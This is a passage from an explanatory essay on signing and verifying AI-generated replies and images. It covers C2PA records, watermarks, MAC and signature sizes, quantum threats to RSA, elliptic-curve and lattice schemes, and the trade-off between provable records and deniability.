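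The chance that a signing key will be stolen depends on what a forgery is worth. The strongest attacker in Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva's threat model compromises a C2PA signing key with an assumed budget of less than $50,000. Nobody would spend that much to fake a chatbot's answer to a homework question, but someone who has bet against a company's shares might spend much more. An editor should therefore be more careful with a signed reply that could move a share price.

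The issuer can make key theft less useful by publishing the hashes of all its signatures every hour, as it could with HMAC tags. The editor would accept a reply only if its signature is valid and the signature's hash is in the list for that hour. A thief with the key would also have to get the forged signature's hash into the list before the hour ended. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, and it is independent of the theft, the total chance that a forgery is accepted falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A thief who controls the issuer's servers could probably both steal the key and add to the list, so the issuer should run the list on separate machines.

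### When there is no record

Suppose a company attaches a signed record to every picture its AI system makes, but nine copies in ten lose the record through resaving, screenshots or uploads. If an editor receives a picture, the chance that the record is missing is 0.9 if the company's system made the picture and about 1 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.9, so the editor learns almost nothing about the picture's origin from the missing record. The ratio is even closer to 1 when someone wants to pass the picture off as a photograph, because they will remove the record on purpose.

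Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a missing record could count against a picture only if people signed everything, including ordinary photographs. Signing is far from universal, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labelling. Treating unsigned pictures as suspect would also be unfair to anyone with an older camera.

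An issuer can make lost records recoverable by keeping a copy of each signed record and hiding an identifier for it in the picture as a watermark, as Young and colleagues recommend. If the user has only a screenshot of the dosing chart, the newspaper's software can read the identifier, fetch the stored record and check its signature. If the record includes a small copy of the original chart, the editor can see that the dose was "10 ml" even though the screenshot shows "50 ml".

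The signature in this case proves that the stored record is genuine, but the screenshot's pixels no longer match the record's hash, so only the watermark links the two. If someone copied the watermark onto another picture, it would bring up a genuine record for the wrong image. The editor should therefore always compare the two pictures by eye. Young and colleagues still class a valid record as a high-confidence result, whether it is recovered through a watermark or found in the file itself.

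A fingerprint is another way to find a lost record. It is a short value computed so that similar pictures get similar values. The issuer stores one for every picture it makes, and checks a screenshot by computing its fingerprint and searching for a close match. This method adds nothing to the picture that someone could remove. But the database grows with every output, and two different pictures can have similar fingerprints. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints can't give high-confidence results and suggest leaving them to investigators who examine important cases by hand.

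They also recommend that public checking tools display only high-confidence results, because people misread weak ones. Even an accurate record can mislead. If someone uses an AI editor to change a patch of sky in a genuine photograph of a police beating, the new record correctly lists an AI edit. A website that then labels the whole picture "AI" helps the police deny the beating. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They want checking sites to show which part of a picture was edited and, where possible, what it looked like before.

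### The size of a tag

The size gap between MACs and signatures is wider for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Among these, NIST has standardised SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions, and ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions). The table gives the sizes in their standard formats; the ML-DSA-44 figures also appear in a March talk by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST.

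| Method | Tag or signature | Key the checker needs | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-CCM | 4–16 bytes | 16–32 bytes, secret | Small |
| HMAC-SHA256 | 32 bytes, or fewer if shortened | 32 bytes, secret | Small |
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes, public | Breaks it |
| ML-DSA-44 (smallest) | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes, public | No practical attack known |
| ML-DSA-87 (strongest) | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes, public | No practical attack known |
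| SLH-DSA (shortest signatures) | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes, public | Small |

A company that sends a billion replies a day would produce 16 gigabytes of CCM tags, 64 gigabytes of Ed25519 signatures or nearly 8 terabytes of SLH-DSA signatures. The code printed under a reply would be 86 characters long with Ed25519 and more than 3,200 with ML-DSA-44, which is too long for a six-word answer.

A C2PA record also contains certificates, each with its own public key and signature. With one certificate for the issuer and one for an intermediate authority, the keys and signatures take up 2,420 + 2 × (1,312 + 2,420) = 9,884 bytes in ML-DSA-44, compared with 256 in Ed25519. This hardly matters in a two-megabyte picture. In chat text, where C2PA hides each byte of the record as an invisible character of up to four bytes, the ML-DSA-44 keys and signatures would add nearly 40 kilobytes.

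Signing also takes more computation. An HMAC on a short reply needs a few hash computations, while the version of SLH-DSA in the table needs about two million. An issuer can spread that computation over many replies by signing only the root of an hourly hash tree, but each user then has to wait until the end of the hour for proof.

### Why quantum computers threaten signatures more than MACs

An RSA public key includes a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them by detecting a repeating pattern. For *N* = 15, the powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the sequence repeats, so the pattern has a length of 4. Halfway through it, 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15.

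With the 617-digit numbers in common use, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly. A version of the same method would recover the private keys of ECDSA and Ed25519, though nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough for either attack.

A MAC has no public key for an attacker to analyse. The best general quantum attack is to search for the secret key with Grover's algorithm, which would find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ on an ordinary computer. At a billion steps a second this would take 585 years, and because the search is hard to divide among machines, a hundred of them would finish only ten times sooner. An issuer worried about this can use a 256-bit key, which would take 2¹²⁸ steps to find. Grover's algorithm doesn't help an attacker guess tags by sending them to the issuer's checking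 service, since the service answers one guess at a time.

In the slides *NIST PQC The Road Ahead*, NIST's Dustin Moody (2023) described the effect of quantum computers on AES and hash functions as "less dramatic" than the effect on public-key methods. NIST does not expect to need to replace its AES or hash function standards, according to its draft plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024).

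AI systems are now finding attacks. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys good enough to sign with for a small version of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. The same model improved the best attack on AES-128 reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds, but the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect. Full AES, on which CCM depends, remains unbroken.

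In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they said the post-quantum standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses, which suggests the problem is in older public-key methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

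### Records that have to last for decades

NIST's final plan, published in October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Organisations can keep using them for a while if they accept some risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035, and federal agencies have a 2031 milestone for signatures, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). All seven algorithms that C2PA allowed in version 2.3 are RSA or elliptic-curve methods.

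These dates leave plenty of time for website logins. Moody and colleagues note that a login check is sound as long as nobody can break the algorithm at the time. But somebody may check a provenance record decades after it was signed. Suppose that in 2045 a forger has a large quantum computer. The forger takes the issuer's 2026 public key from any picture the issuer signed that year, computes the private key, and signs an invented reply with a 2026 date. An ordinary time stamp wouldn't help distinguish the fake from a real 2026 reply, because the time stamp is also a signature and the forger can recover the time-stamping authority's old key in the same way.

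The holder of a real record can prevent this by acting before such computers exist. A library could have an authority time-stamp its old records again with a post-quantum signature, or publish one hash of the whole collection in print. A forgery made in 2045 would lack the earlier stamp. But someone has to do this for every record that may matter one day, and few users will think to do it for a chat about a child's medicine.

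The issuer could avoid the problem by signing with ML-DSA from the start, but in November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of lattices ML-DSA uses, which made some people doubt this choice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the work needed for the attack grows much more slowly than previously believed as *n*, the size of the lattice's basic building block, increases. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, an amount of work that grows like 2ⁿ is squared, while one that grows like *n* to the power log₂ *n* rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

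These small figures show only how the work required grows. The real attack has enormous extra factors, and according to CIRG it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-DSA-44. The stronger versions of ML-DSA also add blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so they don't provide the growth in *n* that the attack exploits.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises companies that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to cause harm than the attack. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that a company can quickly replace one scheme with another. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and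 remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up the transition and cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve.

This advice is consistent because the right scheme depends on how long a signature has to last. A signature that a shop checks within seconds can use ML-DSA today, and the shop can change schemes later. An issuer can't change the signature on a picture that it sent out years ago, so it should sign records that may end up in court in 2056 with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A forger would then have to break both schemes, which rest on unrelated mathematics. Together, the two signatures take up 10,276 bytes in their smallest versions. Checking software must require both, or a forger who had broken one scheme could leave out the other signature.

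### The case against proof for everyone

In 2004, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer argued that a signature's ability to convince anyone, so far treated here as an advantage, is a defect in private conversation. A spoken conversation leaves no proof of what was said, but if two friends sign their messages, either one can prove to anyone what the other wrote, and so can a thief who steals one of their computers.

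Their alternative, Off-the-Record Messaging, uses MACs, which let the two friends verify each other's messages but, like a CCM tag, prove nothing to outsiders. The software also publishes old MAC keys after use, so that anybody could have made the tags on an old transcript. Cryptographers call this property deniability.

Mail providers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM so that the receiving provider can detect forged sender addresses. The receiving provider needs the signature for perhaps a few days, but it stays in the saved message and people can check it years later. This unintentionally removed email's deniability. In 2016, after WikiLeaks published emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, people used DKIM signatures to confirm that many were genuine.

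In 2020 Matthew Green, the cryptographer who later tested the encrypted reasoning fields, asked Google to change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, and a thief could no longer prove that a stolen one was real. Delivery would work as before, since providers check signatures when a message arrives. Green's critics replied that the signatures had helped journalists verify real leaks about powerful people. Also, anyone who time-stamped a signed email before the key was published could still prove it was real.

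The argument applies strongly to chatbots. People ask them about illnesses, debts and marriages. If the issuer signs every exchange, an abusive husband who copies his wife's chat history can prove the copy is genuine. The signature wouldn't show who typed the questions, but names and details in the text often would. If he had only a screenshot, she could claim it was fake.

In the painkiller case, though, the user wants to prove the conversation and a company wants to deny it. In Off-the-Record Messaging, both sides give up the ability to prove what the other wrote in exchange for privacy, but a chatbot has no private life to protect. If the issuer uses only MACs, the property that protects the user's privacy also lets the company deny a harmful answer.

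A court can admit evidence without a signature. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva explain, whoever presents an item need only offer enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine. A parent's testimony and a screenshot may be enough to get the reply admitted. But the jury still has to decide how much to believe them, and the company may have deleted its logs. This also weakens the case for deniability, because a jury willing to believe a screenshot would believe it even if it were stolen.

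An issuer can reduce the conflict by signing the question and the reply as separate digests, each with its own random value. The user can then prove the reply while keeping the question private, or delete the random values so that a thief can't prove either one, though this works only if the user deletes them before the theft. The issuer could also publish its signing keys after two years, along the lines of Green's proposal. The newspaper would then have two years to check a reply and have it time-stamped before old chats became deniable, but some harms take longer than that to reach a court.

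### Signatures for a chosen reader

In 1996 Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo proposed a signature that convinces only one chosen person, called the designated verifier. It proves that "either the issuer signed this, or the verifier did". The verifier knows they didn't sign it, so the issuer must have. Nobody else can tell from the signature which of the two signed.

The method uses two linked puzzles, one for the issuer's key and one for the verifier's, each with a challenge number. Someone with a puzzle's private key can answer any challenge, but anyone else can only prepare an answer to a challenge picked in advance. The two challenges must add up to a hash of the message and both puzzles' opening values.

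Suppose the total is 70. The issuer had picked 25 in advance for the verifier's puzzle and prepared a fake answer to it. That leaves 45 for its own puzzle, which it answers with its private key. The verifier could have done the reverse by picking 45 in advance for the issuer's puzzle and using their own key to answer the remaining 25. The signature contains two challenges and two correct answers, and nothing in it shows which answer was prepared in advance.

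If the user is the designated verifier, the result resembles a CCM tag, since the newspaper can't tell whether the issuer or the user made it. Unlike with a CCM tag, the newspaper can check it with the two public keys, which rules out strangers and made-up keys.

The issuer could instead designate a regulator and attach the signature to every reply. The user couldn't forge it, because the user has neither the issuer's private key nor the regulator's. The user's software could also check it on arrival, which it couldn't do with the hundred newsroom MACs, so the issuer could have filled those with random bytes. If the company later denied the painkiller reply, the user could take it to the regulator, who would know that the company had signed it.

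A thief who stole the chat could show its signature to anyone. The public would conclude that either the company or the regulator had made it, and few people would believe that the regulator had forged a chat about someone's marriage. The signature would then be almost as convincing as an ordinary one. A more trustworthy verifier therefore gives the user less deniability.

A stricter version encrypts the signature so that only the verifier can check it. A thief then can't use it to prove to the public where a reply came from, but the user again can't tell a real signature from random bytes when the reply arrives. The regulator could offer to check a random sample of replies for users, which would catch an issuer that often attached bad signatures but probably not one that did so for a single embarrassing answer.
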